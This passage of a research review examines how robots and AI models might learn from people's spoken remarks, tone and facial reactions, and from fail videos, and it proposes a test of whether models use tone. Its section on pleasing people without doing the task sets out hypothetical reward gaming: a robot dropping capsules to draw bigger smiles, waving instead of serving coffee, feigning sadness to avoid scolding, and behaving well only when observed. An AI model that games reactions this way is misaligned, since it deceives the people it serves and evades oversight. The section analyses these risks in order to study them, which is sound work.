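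Sojib and colleagues assume that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. If most people bumped the same lever, their program could treat the bump as part of the task. Listening for "Whoops!" might catch this mistake, because people may say it even when many others have made the same one. Looking for unusual behaviour could catch some of the accidents that nobody mentioned.

### A remark that comes one step late

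All these calculations assume the robot knows which step the person was talking about. In another invented example, a person shows a robot how to serve a cup of tea in four steps and knocks a spoon off the table during the second. They are concentrating on the cup, so they say "Whoops!" only after the third step.

The robot uses the 77 percent figure from earlier and drops any step it judges more likely than not to be an accident. The table shows how likely it thinks each step is to be an accident, depending on how it handles the remark.

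| Step | Should the robot copy it? | Remark matched to the right step | Remark matched to the latest step | Remark shared between steps 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Picks up the cup | Yes | 4%, keeps it | 4%, keeps it | 4%, keeps it |
| 2. Knocks off the spoon | No | 77%, drops it | 4%, keeps it | 41%, keeps it |
| 3. Puts the cup on the saucer | Yes | 4%, keeps it | 77%, drops it | 41%, keeps it |
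| 4. Lets go of the cup | Yes | 4%, keeps it | 4%, keeps it | 4%, keeps it |

If the robot matches the remark to the latest step, it learns to knock off the spoon and has no example of putting the cup on the saucer. It would do better to ignore the remark, because it would then at least keep all the steps it needs. Toddlers face the same credit assignment problem when "There!" comes between two movements.

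In the last column, the robot treats the remark as equally likely to refer to either step. This avoids the worst mistake, but the robot still copies the accident. Weighting the steps by these probabilities wouldn't solve the problem either, because the good and bad steps would get the same weight.

A camera could show which of the two steps was an accident. Suppose exactly one was, and that something falls during 30 percent of accidental steps and 1 percent of intended ones. If the camera sees something fall only in step 2, the chance that step 2 was the accident rises from 50 to 98 percent.

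A late remark is especially harmful when the next step fixes the problem. If the person had caught the falling spoon in step 3, a robot that discarded that step would lose a useful example of how to recover.

Saran and colleagues did not report how long after an error people spoke, but other researchers have found ways to deal with timing. Knierim and colleagues found that their player used "yes" and "no" both to react to what had just happened and to anticipate what was coming, so they matched each word to the play from half a second before it to half a second after it. That window would be too short for the tea example. Sliwowski and colleagues' operator avoided much of the problem by pressing a key between actions.

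Bahety and colleagues treat the few steps just before a person takes control as evidence of what went wrong. People may also take over late, so the system checks its explanation against all the corrections of the same kind. Annotators need a rule too, because they know how the recording ends. *FLORA* (2026) has a robot's actions scored every half second, and under its scoring instructions a later recovery must not improve the score of an earlier moment. Catching the spoon, for example, would not raise the score for knocking it off.

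### Silence and differences between people

A robot can't safely assume that nothing went wrong just because a person says nothing. The meaning of silence depends on how often that person makes mistakes and how often they comment on them. The people in this table are invented, and the first two are from the earlier example.

| Demonstrator | Steps that are accidents | Says "Whoops!" after accidents | Says it after intended steps | Chance of an accident after "Whoops!" | Chance of an accident after silence |
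|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10% | 60% | 2% | 77% | 4% |
| Joker | 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Quiet person | 10% | 10% | 2% | 36% | 9% |
| Beginner | 25% | 60% | 2% | 91% | 12% |

When the quiet person says nothing, the chance of an accident stays close to the 10 percent the robot assumed before listening. "Whoops!" from the beginner is a more reliable sign of an accident than usual, but the beginner's silent steps are also more likely to be accidents.

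Real people do differ in these ways. The students whom Saran and colleagues had not asked to narrate spoke, on average, for 28 percent of the time they were moving the arm, but the standard deviation was about 36 percentage points. Some must have said hardly anything while others talked for much of the time. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) notes that beginners typically make more errors than experts when steering a robot by remote control, so a robot shouldn't assume the same accident rate for both.

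When people have agreed to narrate, their silence can be a sign of trouble. The narrators in 2022 were silent for 43 percent of the time during errors and 30 percent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, a silent moment raises the chance of an error from about 25 to 32 percent. That increase is too small to label a step by itself, but silence from the people in the table points away from an error.

Tone varies between people as well. When Knierim and colleagues had 14 people react to a game character's moves, one person's "yes" tended to be louder after worse moves, the reverse of what one might expect. Accents can cause trouble even when a robot only has to follow instructions. Nan and colleagues found that a simpler version of their model did much worse with accents that were not in its training data, while a version that learned about sound and the task separately did well. The students in the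 2022 study were all proficient English speakers from one university, so the study offers little evidence about other accents or languages.

A short practice session in which someone marks the accidents by hand wouldn't teach a robot much about each person's habits, because accidents are rare. Fifty steps from the typical person would contain about five accidents, with "Whoops!" after perhaps three of them. Someone who says it after only 30 percent of accidents on average would still say it after at least three of the five in about one session in six.

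It may be easier to ask people to comment on their mistakes. Saran and colleagues' narrators talked for 72 percent of the time while moving the arm, compared with 28 percent for the others, and produced nearly all the frustration and surprise that annotators heard. In a user study for *CIVIL* (2025), people with only a few minutes' practice used spoken or written prompts and physical markers to tell a robot which features of a task mattered, and said this fitted easily into their teaching. Saying "Whoops!" after every accident, and at no other time, would be less demanding, but people might still forget while struggling to move a robot's arm.

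## Robots that learn from people's tone and faces

A robot can also learn from people's reactions to what it does. Someone who sees a robot drop a cup may groan or wince without meaning to teach it anything. A program can turn such reactions into a score, which the robot can learn to raise. People don't have to do extra work, but the score is useful only if the program interprets their voices and faces correctly.

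### Praise and scolding

Kismet, a robot head with movable ears, eyebrows and lips, was an early system that used only the voice. In *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, Breazeal and Aryananda (2002) describe how it sorted speech into approval, prohibition, attention, soothing and neutral speech. It relied on the melodies that Anne Fernald had found in mothers' speech to infants, not on the words. Kismet looked like a very young creature, which encouraged people to exaggerate these melodies.

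Breazeal and Aryananda trained the program on 726 utterances by two women who often worked with Kismet. To sort new speech, the program first used loudness to separate soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything else. Among the louder utterances, it used pitch and changes in loudness to identify prohibition. It then looked for a strong rise and fall in pitch to tell approval from attention, which was the hardest step.

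The program correctly sorted 82 percent of 371 new utterances by the same two women. Five other women then spoke to Kismet in English, French, German, Indonesian or Russian, and an observer rated how strongly each utterance expressed its message. The table shows how many utterances the program sorted correctly.

| Message | The two familiar women | New women, strong | New women, medium | New women, weak |
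|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 64 of 84 | 14 of 18 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 14 |
| Attention | 55 of 77 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 24 | 7 of 16 |
| Prohibition | 78 of 80 | 20 of 23 | 12 of 36 | 6 of 20 |
| Soothing | 55 of 68 | 16 of 26 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 4 |

The program correctly classified about 52 percent of the new women's utterances when neutral speech was included. It did much better on strong utterances than on weak ones. It often misclassified calls for attention as approval, partly because the women said "Kismet" with a pitch that rose and fell.

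However, the program never mistook a prohibition for approval, even with the new women. For a robot that learns from the voice, that error would be worse than missing the scolding altogether, because it would teach the robot to repeat a mistake.

Kismet responded to the voice only by changing its expression, looking pleased after praise and sad after a scolding. It did not use the voice to learn a task. In 2007, Kim and Scassellati's *Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback* described a humanoid robot, Nico, that adjusted the way it waved according to whether a tutor sounded approving or disapproving. Nico used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each choice leads to and corrects the estimate as rewards arrive. Waving was a sensible task for this because the quality of a wave depends largely on whether people like it.

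Most learning programs are designed for more consistent vocal rewards than people give. In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Tsui, Scassellati and colleagues (2009) had people talk to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. They spoke with strong feeling without being asked to, but what they said depended on how well the dinosaur had done before, and they often spoke before it had finished an action. The researchers distinguish direction before an action, guidance while the robot is showing what it is about to do, and feedback afterwards. A program that treats all three as feedback could reward the wrong action.

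### Learning a reward from faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a program could learn from the faces of people who weren't trying to teach it. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a small bus drive around a grid on a screen. The bus earned $6 for picking up a passenger and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car.

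The viewers had a stake in these results. Each started with 12 dollars in poker chips, paid 4 dollars a round to lease the bus for three rounds, and gained or lost chips depending on how the bus did. At the end, they exchanged their chips for a gift card. They knew a camera was recording their reactions, but not that a program would learn from them. The bus gave them plenty to react to, since it sometimes headed for passengers and sometimes for roadblocks or parked cars.

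Before Cui and colleagues trained a program, six of them tried the task. They watched the viewers' faces beside a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by value. The team scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order, −1 if every pair is reversed, and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60 percent of the pairs in the right order. The best scored 0.57, or about 78 percent, and was the only one who clearly did better than chance.

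The program used existing software to measure movements of the face and head in the video. From these, a neural network estimated how likely it was that the viewer had just seen a gain of 6, a loss of 1 or a loss of 5. The program then considered all six ways of matching the three values to the three kinds of object, and updated the probability of each after every event:

$$P(m \mid q, x) \propto P(q \mid x, m)\,P(m).$$

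Here $m$ is one way of matching values to objects, $P(m)$ is its probability before the event, $x$ is the viewer's reaction and $q$ is the reward for the event. Suppose the bus hits a parked car, and the viewer's face suggests a 50 percent chance of a large gain, 30 percent of a small loss and 20 percent of a large loss. The program multiplies by 0.5 the probability of any match in which parked cars are worth 6 dollars, and by 0.2 the probability of any match in which they cost 5 dollars. It then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

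This lets weak evidence accumulate. If each reaction gives the right match a probability of 0.45 and a wrong one 0.35, ten reactions favour the right match by about 12 to 1. But this works only if the program's mistakes tend to cancel out. If a viewer smiles at every crash and the program classifies smiles as pleasure, each crash raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

### From the driving game to a robot arm

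Cui and colleagues tested the program on rounds that were not in its training data, and it ranked the objects better than chance (p = .002). The training data did include other rounds with the same viewers.

A live test with ten new people was harder. The program updated its estimates as each person watched one round, and the bus followed whichever plan currently seemed best. The bus earned more than the average for random movement in nine of the ten rounds. In seven, the program ended up favouring values that would lead the bus to drive well, but only three rounds ended with the program confident that passengers were the most valuable. Because of the pandemic, the researchers tested friends at home, without paying them or letting them practise the game. The friends may therefore have cared less about the bus and reacted less than the original viewers.

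Fourteen of the original viewers also watched a robot arm sort objects. They earned 2 dollars when it put a can in the recycling bin and lost 1 dollar when it put in anything else. Cui and colleagues used the program trained on the driving game to score how positive the viewers' faces looked during each of eight movements, then averaged the scores across viewers. The ranking of movements by average score agreed fairly well with the money earned (τ = 0.70, p = .034).

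This is good evidence that what the program had learned about faces was not specific to the driving game. But the researchers had programmed all the arm's movements in advance, so the arm did not learn from the faces. The ranking also pooled reactions from several people the program had already been trained on, while a robot at home might have only one person to watch.

The program also needed clear events. When Cui and colleagues tried to predict how good each move was, including moves that earned nothing, their models did no better on new data than always guessing the average. A viewer's face may therefore show that the bus has hit a car without showing that it took a wrong turn ten seconds earlier.

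### Detecting errors in 2025 and 2026

Much of the newer work has the easier goal of detecting from people's reactions whether a robot has made an error. Even this is difficult with people the program has not seen before.

*ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes the second in a series of competitions to detect errors that machines make in conversation. The organisers supplied nearly 16 hours of conversations between 42 people and either a social robot or a voice assistant. The machines made 414 errors, such as interrupting people or failing to answer. The organisers' own program used transcripts and measurements of people's faces, heads and voices. In conversations with people new to the program, it found 40 percent of the errors and raised 163 false alarms. The published scores imply that roughly five out of six alarms were false. Two teams did better than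 this program.

*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 competition, in which the organisers released webcam videos of people at home instead of measurements. One task used videos of 45 people watching clips of robots and humans, and a program had to tell from their faces whether a clip showed a failure. The other used videos of 29 people watching clips that stopped before the outcome, and a program had to tell whether they expected it to be good or bad.

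The organisers' programs did little better than guessing on either task. In the first, 87 percent of the test videos showed reactions to a failure, so a program that always answered "failure" would be right that often. The organisers therefore averaged their program's accuracy on the failure clips and its accuracy on the other clips, which gave 50.4 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. On the second task, their program scored 0.564, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Three teams beat the organisers' program on at least one task.

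Programs that detect errors from people's reactions do better when they can learn how a particular person reacts. In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) used cameras on a neckband to record 25 people as they watched clips with and without errors. With new people, their best program correctly judged whether there was an error 65.8 percent of the time, compared with about 58 percent for always answering "no error". After training on 5 percent of a person's own recordings, the program was right 84.7 percent of the time on the rest.

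Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) trained a program separately on each of 26 people and reported 93.5 percent accuracy in *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*. They did not test it on new people.

Both of these scores may be too high. The researchers chose the training data at random from the same recordings they used for testing, so a program could train on one moment of a frown and be tested on the next. Liu and colleagues also labeled every moment before the robot's first error "no error" and every moment after it "error". A program could therefore do well by detecting that someone had changed position or grown tired as the conversation went on. When they trained the program only on the time before the errors and the reactions to the first error, then tested it on later errors, accuracy fell to 74 percent.

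### Why reactions are easy to misread

Outside the laboratory, people have other things to react to besides the robot. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people in 39 visits. People reacted to 42 of the robot's 43 errors, but they did many of the same things when nothing had gone wrong.

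| What people did | Share of errors | Share of visits, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiled | 60% | 62% |
| Laughed | 35% | 33% |
| Talked | 49% | 54% |
| Looked shocked | 23% | 3% |
| Grimaced | 21% | 0% |
| Helped the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

The columns are not quite comparable, because people have more time to smile during a whole visit than during a single error. This makes the last three rows more striking, since people did these things more often during errors despite having less time. A robot might learn more from someone reaching in to help than from their smile.

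People also smiled and talked because of their companions, passers-by and phones. Groups said about 69 sentences per visit, compared with three for people on their own. Groups told the robot much more about its errors, but also talked far more about other things. Stiber and colleagues suggest using people's gaze to work out what they are reacting to, and giving more weight to reactions that several people share.

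Timing makes credit assignment harder. In the driving game, most reactions began within about four seconds of an event, and some began before it. In the hallway, the delay averaged 19 seconds but varied greatly. By then, the robot might be doing something else correctly.

Even when people react to the robot itself, it may not have made an error. Some people thought the coffee robot had gone wrong when it gripped a cup tightly, although its designers had intended the tight grip. Others reacted because it got something right. One person, who had seen it fail to pick up a capsule on an earlier visit, said, "oh it worked this time."

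Smiles are an especially unreliable cue. They were common in the driving game but did not clearly go with either gains or losses, whereas frowns tended to follow losses and nods gains. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier systems had treated a smile as approval.

A smile or laugh may be a sign of embarrassment rather than approval. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to direct a "trainee robot", played by a human actor, as it sorted clothes into baskets. When it made mistakes, people often laughed nervously, apologised or wondered whether their own instructions had been wrong. One participant said "I'm sorry", laughed, and asked it to take the item out of the basket. A program that counted the laugh as approval would have rewarded the mistake.

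Surprise can mislead a robot too. In *RFM-HRI*, Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026) studied 41 people who used a robotic cart to find medical supplies. People reported confusion, annoyance and frustration after failures, but surprise and relief after successes, perhaps because they hadn't expected the cart to work.

In the laundry study, a few people calmly repeated their instructions after an error, with no visible change in their faces or movements. A robot could mistake their patience for satisfaction. This helps explain why programs do better when they are trained on examples from the person they will be watching, although that person has to provide the examples first.

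Barnard and colleagues found that people's reactions also generally weakened as a robot's errors continued, perhaps because people had accepted the errors or given up. One person in the laundry study laughed, smiled and leaned forward at the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" at the fourth. If a robot treated a weaker reaction as a sign of a smaller error, it would register an improvement while repeating the same mistake.

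But people don't always become calmer. With the medical cart, people became less confused but more frustrated as the failures continued. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who were confused at first later pursed their lips and spoke impatiently. In the hallway, some people who saw several errors looked at their phones or walked away, while others stepped in to help. A robot therefore can't account for people getting used to its errors just by assuming that everyone's reactions fade at the same rate.

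### Pleasing people without doing the task

Even a robot that reads reactions correctly may find ways to please people without doing what they wanted. If its reward is a pleased reaction, it is rewarded just as much for these as for doing the task.

The closest evidence comes from the robot Kismet. When women scolded it at Breazeal and Aryananda's request, it lowered its head and looked sad. Several of the women felt guilty and often stopped at once. Another giggled when Kismet smiled at a scolding. Kismet's expressions changed how people treated it, although the robot had not corrected any mistake.

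Kismet's designers programmed these expressions, and the robot did not learn to use them to avoid being scolded. But a robot that could choose its own expressions, and that lost points whenever someone scolded it, might learn to look sad after a mistake, since that would be easier than learning to avoid the mistake.

Cui and colleagues describe work by Zadok and colleagues, who trained a program to predict when people would smile while demonstrating a task, and then steered another program towards situations where a smile was likely. This helped the second program explore, which is useful early in training but isn't the same as finishing the task.

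A robot could also get more pleased reactions, and so a higher score, by failing first, if people are more pleased by a success after a failure than by an ordinary success. One person who had seen the coffee robot make an error on an earlier visit leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs up when it later worked.

The table gives an invented example. The robot gets one point whenever an order ends with a pleased reaction.

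| What the robot does | Coffee served | Pleased if served | Pleased if not served | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes coffee normally | 90% | 30% | 10% | 0.28 |
| Drops a capsule, then makes coffee | 90% | 60% | 10% | 0.55 |
| Waves and makes no coffee | 0% | – | 50% | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the robot would learn to drop capsules, and even waving would score higher than making coffee normally. Suppose the designer adds a point for every cup served. The averages become 1.18 for making coffee normally, 1.45 for dropping capsules and 0.50 for waving, so waving now scores lowest, but dropping capsules still scores highest. To change that, the designer would have to subtract more than 0.27 points for each dropped capsule. The robot would also need a sensor or some other way to detect the drop without relying on anyone's face.

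A robot that learned only from people's reactions would also not be penalized for mistakes nobody saw. After an action had angered Nina, toddlers avoided it mainly when she could see them, and a robot could learn to be careful only around people for a similar reason.

The driving game left little room for such tricks. The bus had no face and could not speak, and the viewers' pay depended on how well it drove. While the program was learning to read faces, the bus's choices did not depend on the viewers' reactions. This design suited a test of whether faces carry information about reward, but it can't show what a robot would do if it could influence the faces it was learning from.

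Researchers could train two coffee robots on people's reactions for several weeks, one with an expressive face like Kismet's and one with no face. They would count the cups served and the capsules dropped separately from the reactions. If the robot with a face got a higher score from people's reactions but didn't make coffee any more reliably, it would probably have learned to please people rather than to do the task better.

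## AI models judging from video or speech whether an act was an accident

A robot would depend less on people's reactions if it could tell when somebody has made a mistake. Toddlers do this in the two-action experiments, where the intended and accidental movements look almost the same and the adult's voice distinguishes them. AI researchers have mostly tested the skills involved separately. Some test models on videos in which a person visibly falls, drops something or crashes, and others use voice recordings with no accompanying action.

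Models have quickly improved at answering questions about films. When they listen to speech, some respond to tone, while others rely almost entirely on the words. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test in which a model sees two similar movements and only the speaker's tone reveals which was the accident.

### Fail videos

The first large test used "fail" videos, in which people trip, spill things or walk into gates. Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019), in *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, collected 20,338 short clips from YouTube compilations. For about 14,000 of these, three online workers each marked the moment when the action started to become unintentional, and their marks typically differed by about half a second.

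The researchers set three tasks. In the first, a program watched one second of a clip and decided whether the action was intentional, unintentional or changing from one to the other. In the second, it had to find the moment of change in the whole clip. In the third, it had to predict 1.5 seconds ahead whether something would go wrong.

The best program had already learned to recognise actions from a separate collection of over 600,000 labelled videos. It classified 64 percent of the one-second pieces correctly, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It located the moment of change to within a second in 76 percent of clips, while a fourth worker did so in 88 percent. In the prediction task it scored 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

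Some of this success required no understanding of the action. Always choosing a point near the middle of the clip came within a second of the correct moment 53 percent of the time, because the clips were short and things often went wrong about halfway through. In the first task, everything after the marked moment counted as unintentional, so a program could get credit for recognising somebody who was already lying on the ground.

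The clips also mix accidents with failed attempts and bad luck. They include a man who doesn't notice a gate arm, people slipping on ice, and two children in a game that one of them has to lose. The losing child may have meant every movement, which matters to a learner deciding which movements to copy but not to a program that only has to find the moment when things go wrong.

The programs had the most trouble when something in the surroundings caused the accident, such as ice or a bird swooping in. They may have relied partly on how people moved. Epstein and colleagues trained one program to judge a film's playback speed, reasoning that sitting down slowly looks deliberate while dropping suddenly into a seat looks accidental. With the sound off, a program like this might have recognized the accidental movements in the 1998 toy experiment because they were slightly jerkier.

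Epstein and Vondrick (2020), in *Learning Goals from Failure*, used the same clips to train a program to represent what people were trying to do. Context from the rest of the clip helped it classify 77.9 percent of the one-second pieces correctly. The researchers could also look for the smallest change to the program's internal description of a mishap that would get it classified as intentional, then find films of successful actions that matched the changed description. This resembles a toddler completing a failed attempt. But when the program had to name the goal or the failure as a subject, verb and object, its first guess got all three right only about 3 percent of the time.

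*Tragedy Plus Time* (2022) later added labels to the clips for both the action a person was attempting and the unintended one that followed. In *Navigating Hallucinations for Reasoning of Unintentional Activities*, Grover, Vineet and Rawat (2024) asked general-purpose models why an action had gone wrong, and found that the models often described things that were not in the video. *UAL-Bench* (2024) tests whether such models can find the unusual part of a clip.

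### Questions about surprising events

Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *Black Swan*, divided 1,655 of the "Oops!" test clips into a beginning, a main event and an aftermath. In one task, a model saw only the beginning and the aftermath and chose which of three events had happened in between. GPT-4o was right 65 percent of the time, and a person 90 percent. In another, the model saw the whole clip and chose the best description. GPT-4o scored 79 percent and the person 95. The gap was widest when they judged whether a single statement about the whole clip was true, with GPT-4o scoring 60 percent and the person 92.

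In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly at a woman. He meant to swing the pillow but presumably not to hit her with ornaments. A model can choose the right description just by working out what hit what. The collection also includes pranks, in which somebody intended the surprising event. A model could therefore get a perfect score without deciding whether anyone meant to do anything.

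These scores are also old. *Black Swan* tested models from 2024. In the newest published results for the task with the whole clip, from 2025, the open model Qwen2.5-VL scored about 69 percent. *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026) invited teams to beat existing models by mid-April 2026, but as of December the newest models' scores do not seem to be public.

Results on other video questions suggest that a gap measured in 2024 may have shrunk a great deal. *Perception Test 2026* (2026) reports on a competition in which systems answer multiple-choice questions about videos. On questions added in 2025, the best system that year scored 65.4 percent, and the 2026 winner scored 86.2 percent. The winner combined three models, so any one of them alone would probably have done somewhat worse. Eight of the ten questions it did worst on were about physics.

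The models of 2025 still had difficulty with questions about people's goals. Gu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning*, tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real videos. Some questions were only about how things moved, and others depended on what a person was trying to do. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 57 percent correctly, compared with an average of 91 percent for eleven people.

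The models could often recognise the visual details they needed. For 200 of the questions, Gu and colleagues wrote a simpler one about something in the same frames that a model would have to recognise first. Six of seven models did at least 32 percentage points better on the simpler questions. But it isn't clear that intentions were the obstacle. In a small comparison of 50 matched pairs, which included pairs about movement and intention, three models did about equally well on both sides.

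### Finding the surprise

A model can also locate a mishap by keeping track of what it expects. In *SPIKE-RL*, Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-VL write several guesses about what would happen next in a film. The model gave each guess a probability before and after it saw the next frame. The surprise at moment $t$ is

$$S_t = \sum_i P_{\text{after}}(b_i)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{after}}(b_i)}{P_{\text{before}}(b_i)},$$

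where $b_i$ is one of the guesses. Suppose a woman is carrying a tray, and the model gives an 80 percent chance that she keeps walking, 15 percent that she stops and 5 percent that she trips. If the next frame changes these to 90, 8 and 2 percent, the surprise is only 0.04. If it changes them to 5, 5 and 90 percent, the surprise is 2.4. The program marks the mishap where this score is highest.

The table compares the results with those of 2019. The newer programs' scores come from 4,791 of the test clips, not all 6,739.

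| Method | Within 1 second | Within a quarter of a second |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 88.0% | 62.1% |
| Best program of 2019 | 75.9% | 46.7% |
| Always a point near the middle | 53.1% | 21.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, rating each frame directly | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, tracking its guesses | 67.3% | 60.0% |
| The same, after further training | 69.1% | 62.9% |

The trained version matched people to within a quarter of a second, but people often disagreed with one another by more than that. The one-second column is a better guide to whether a program found the right event at all. In that column, the new program missed nearly a third of the mishaps, compared with about an eighth for a person. The new program also did worse than the best program of 2019, although the comparison is imprecise because the clips were selected differently.

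The same model did very badly when it rated each frame directly, so a poor score may reflect how researchers question a model as much as what the model can do.

A surprising act is also not always an accident, since an actor can do something absurd on purpose. Ravi and colleagues used their method to find funny and creative moments in other films, and the points in *Mr. Bean* where the audience laughed. Their program would have trouble telling a joke from a mistake, as would toddlers who noticed only surprising movements.

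### Words and tone

A model could pass the English version of the toy task from a transcript alone, because the adult says "There!" after one action and "Whoops!" after the other. To test whether a model uses tone of voice, researchers have to keep the words the same and change the tone, or make the two conflict.

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) gives an example in which a speaker says the party is fantastic but sounds irritated. The correct answer is anger, but a model chose excitement.

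*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes several other studies from 2026 that found the same bias. Pang and colleagues gave models ten tasks in which an artificial voice conveyed one characteristic and the words another, and the models tended to report the one in the words. Corrêa and colleagues found that four models followed the words when judging emotion, even when told to ignore them. Chen and colleagues found that when the words expressed no emotion, models called the speaker neutral however the voice sounded. A model that ignored the voice in this way would have no cues to use in the Greek-word experiment if it didn't know the words.

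The bias varies a great deal between models. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) compares how three models judged speech in seven styles.

| Model | How far its judgement of tone followed the words |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.7% |
| Chroma | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 27.2% |

These percentages are too high for all three models, because there were many more sentences than styles. When the researchers sorted the sentences into seven groups to match the seven styles, the large difference between Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni remained. For about 31 percent of sentences, Qwen2-Audio also gave the same answer for all seven styles, while Qwen2.5-Omni did so for less than 1 percent.

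Some audio models can therefore detect tone, but a model that changes its answer when the voice changes may still give the wrong answer. Likewise, a toddler who noticed that "Nato" and "Ochi" sounded different would still need to know which tone went with a mistake.

Researchers have proposed two reasons for the bias towards words. The first is that developers often build audio models by adding sound to a model first trained on text, and the bias may persist. The second is that the part of the model that processes sound may lose much of the vocal detail, and the language part may not use some of what remains. If the second explanation is right, better recordings alone wouldn't solve the problem.

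*Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses recordings closer to the infant experiments. The same speaker says the same or nearly the same words in different ways. One set has 430 utterances, each spoken as a question or a statement. Two larger sets, with about 4,300 and 10,100 utterances, vary in the emotion expressed. The researchers left out pairings of a model and a set in which the model had trained on the test recordings.

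The questions and statements are especially relevant to the live Cardiff experiments, where the accidental tone often rose like a question. A model that recognises questions well might pass that version of the toy task but fail the filmed one, which used different intonation.

Four-year-olds have a similar bias towards words. A model whose vocabulary covers almost every word in its input is more like them than like a toddler with a small vocabulary.

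### Which tests hold the movement constant

In most video tests, the accident looks different from an intended action. *AccidentBench* (2025), for example, consists mainly of videos of vehicle accidents, with questions about time, space and intentions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had considerable difficulty with it. But a deliberate crash may look much the same on video as an accidental one, so recognising a crash isn't enough to tell whether the driver intended it.

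Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *IntentQA*, come closer to holding the movement constant. They selected films in which people do physically similar things for different reasons, and kept an example only if all three people who checked it agreed. Someone pointing to a cup may want water if they are at a dining table, or may want the cup washed if it is in a full sink. In one film, a player points somewhere as a trick to distract the children he is playing against. A model can't answer correctly just by recognising that someone is pointing.

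The surroundings in these films are a cue to what a person intends, as the voice is in the toy experiments. But every action in the films, including pointing, is deliberate, so the task is to identify its purpose rather than to judge whether it was an accident.

| Test | Are the movements alike? | What reveals the difference | How a model could succeed without judging whether an act was meant |
|---|---|---|---|
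| "Oops!" clips (Epstein and colleagues) | No | A visible mishap | Notice a fall or its aftermath |
| Surprising events (Chinchure and colleagues) | No | What happens in the film | Describe who or what hit what |
| Similar actions (Li and colleagues) | Roughly | The surroundings | Match the setting to a likely purpose |
| Matched recordings (*Represented but Ignored*) | No movement shown | Tone | Recognise a question or an emotion |
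| Greek words with infants | Nearly | Tone | Choose the action with the more pleasant voice |

The infant experiment also has a loophole, but it is the only one in the table that requires the learner to connect a voice with one of two similar movements.

### A suggested two-action test for models

Researchers could adapt the two-action toys for any model that takes film and sound together. The following design is a suggestion.

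They would film a hand rolling one part of a toy and lifting another, both with the same neutral movement, after which a puppet dances. They would then make two versions of each film with identical pictures. In one, the voice would mark the rolling as intended and the lifting as an accident, and in the other the reverse. A model therefore couldn't tell from the hand's movement which action was marked as intended.

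A test for AI models would have to replace the Greek words, because a large language model probably knows what they mean. Two invented words would be better, each spoken in both tones, so that the model couldn't tell the accident from the intended act by reading a transcript. The toys should also be new, since a model may have read about the original experiment.

Each toy would need eight versions to cover two choices of intended part, two orders and two ways of pairing the words with the tones. Ten toys and five speakers would make 400 films. If its answers were independent, a model that guessed at random would usually choose the intended action in 45 to 55 percent of the films.

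The wording of the question also matters, because "Which action was the accident?" reveals that there was one, and nobody told the toddlers that. The researchers should first ask the model what it would do to make the puppet dance, letting it name one action or both, and only then ask what the person had meant to do. Some films should mark both actions as intended, to check that the model doesn't always leave one out.

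A model might also prefer one part for reasons unrelated to the voice. *ProsodyLM* (2025) deals with a similar problem in a test of emphasis. Some words seem likely to be emphasised whatever the speaker does, so the researchers measured how much a model's expectations changed between recordings of the same sentence. For answers that name only one part, the equivalent score here would be

$$D = P(\text{roll} \mid \text{rolling marked as intended}) - P(\text{roll} \mid \text{rolling marked as an accident}).$$

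If a model chooses the roller 90 percent of the time in the first case and 70 percent in the second, $D$ is 20 points. A model that always chooses the roller scores 0, and one that always follows the voice scores 100. The infants who heard Greek would score about 36 on the turns when they performed only one action, if they had no favourite part. However, their toy rewarded the intended action, and the model's would not.

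The hardest part would be separating intention from pleasantness. Adults could rate several hundred recordings on both. The researchers would then choose some pairs that sound equally pleasant but differ in how intentional they sound, and others that sound equally intentional but differ in pleasantness. Having so many recordings would also let them balance pitch and length. A model that follows intention should have a high $D$ for the first kind of pair and a $D$ near zero for the second, and a model that follows pleasantness should show the reverse.

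The researchers could also delay the first remark so that it came just before the second movement instead of just after the first. A model that attaches each remark to the nearest movement would then start choosing the wrong part. A model that failed only with the delayed remark would have recognised the tone but linked it to the wrong movement.

The two questions could get different answers. A model might correctly classify lifting the second part as a mistake, but still recommend lifting it because the puppet danced straight afterwards. That would be a reasonable guess if the person might not know how the toy worked. To check this, the researchers could show some films in which the person has already made the puppet dance several times with the intended part alone. Uncertainty about the person's knowledge would then no longer justify recommending the accidental action.
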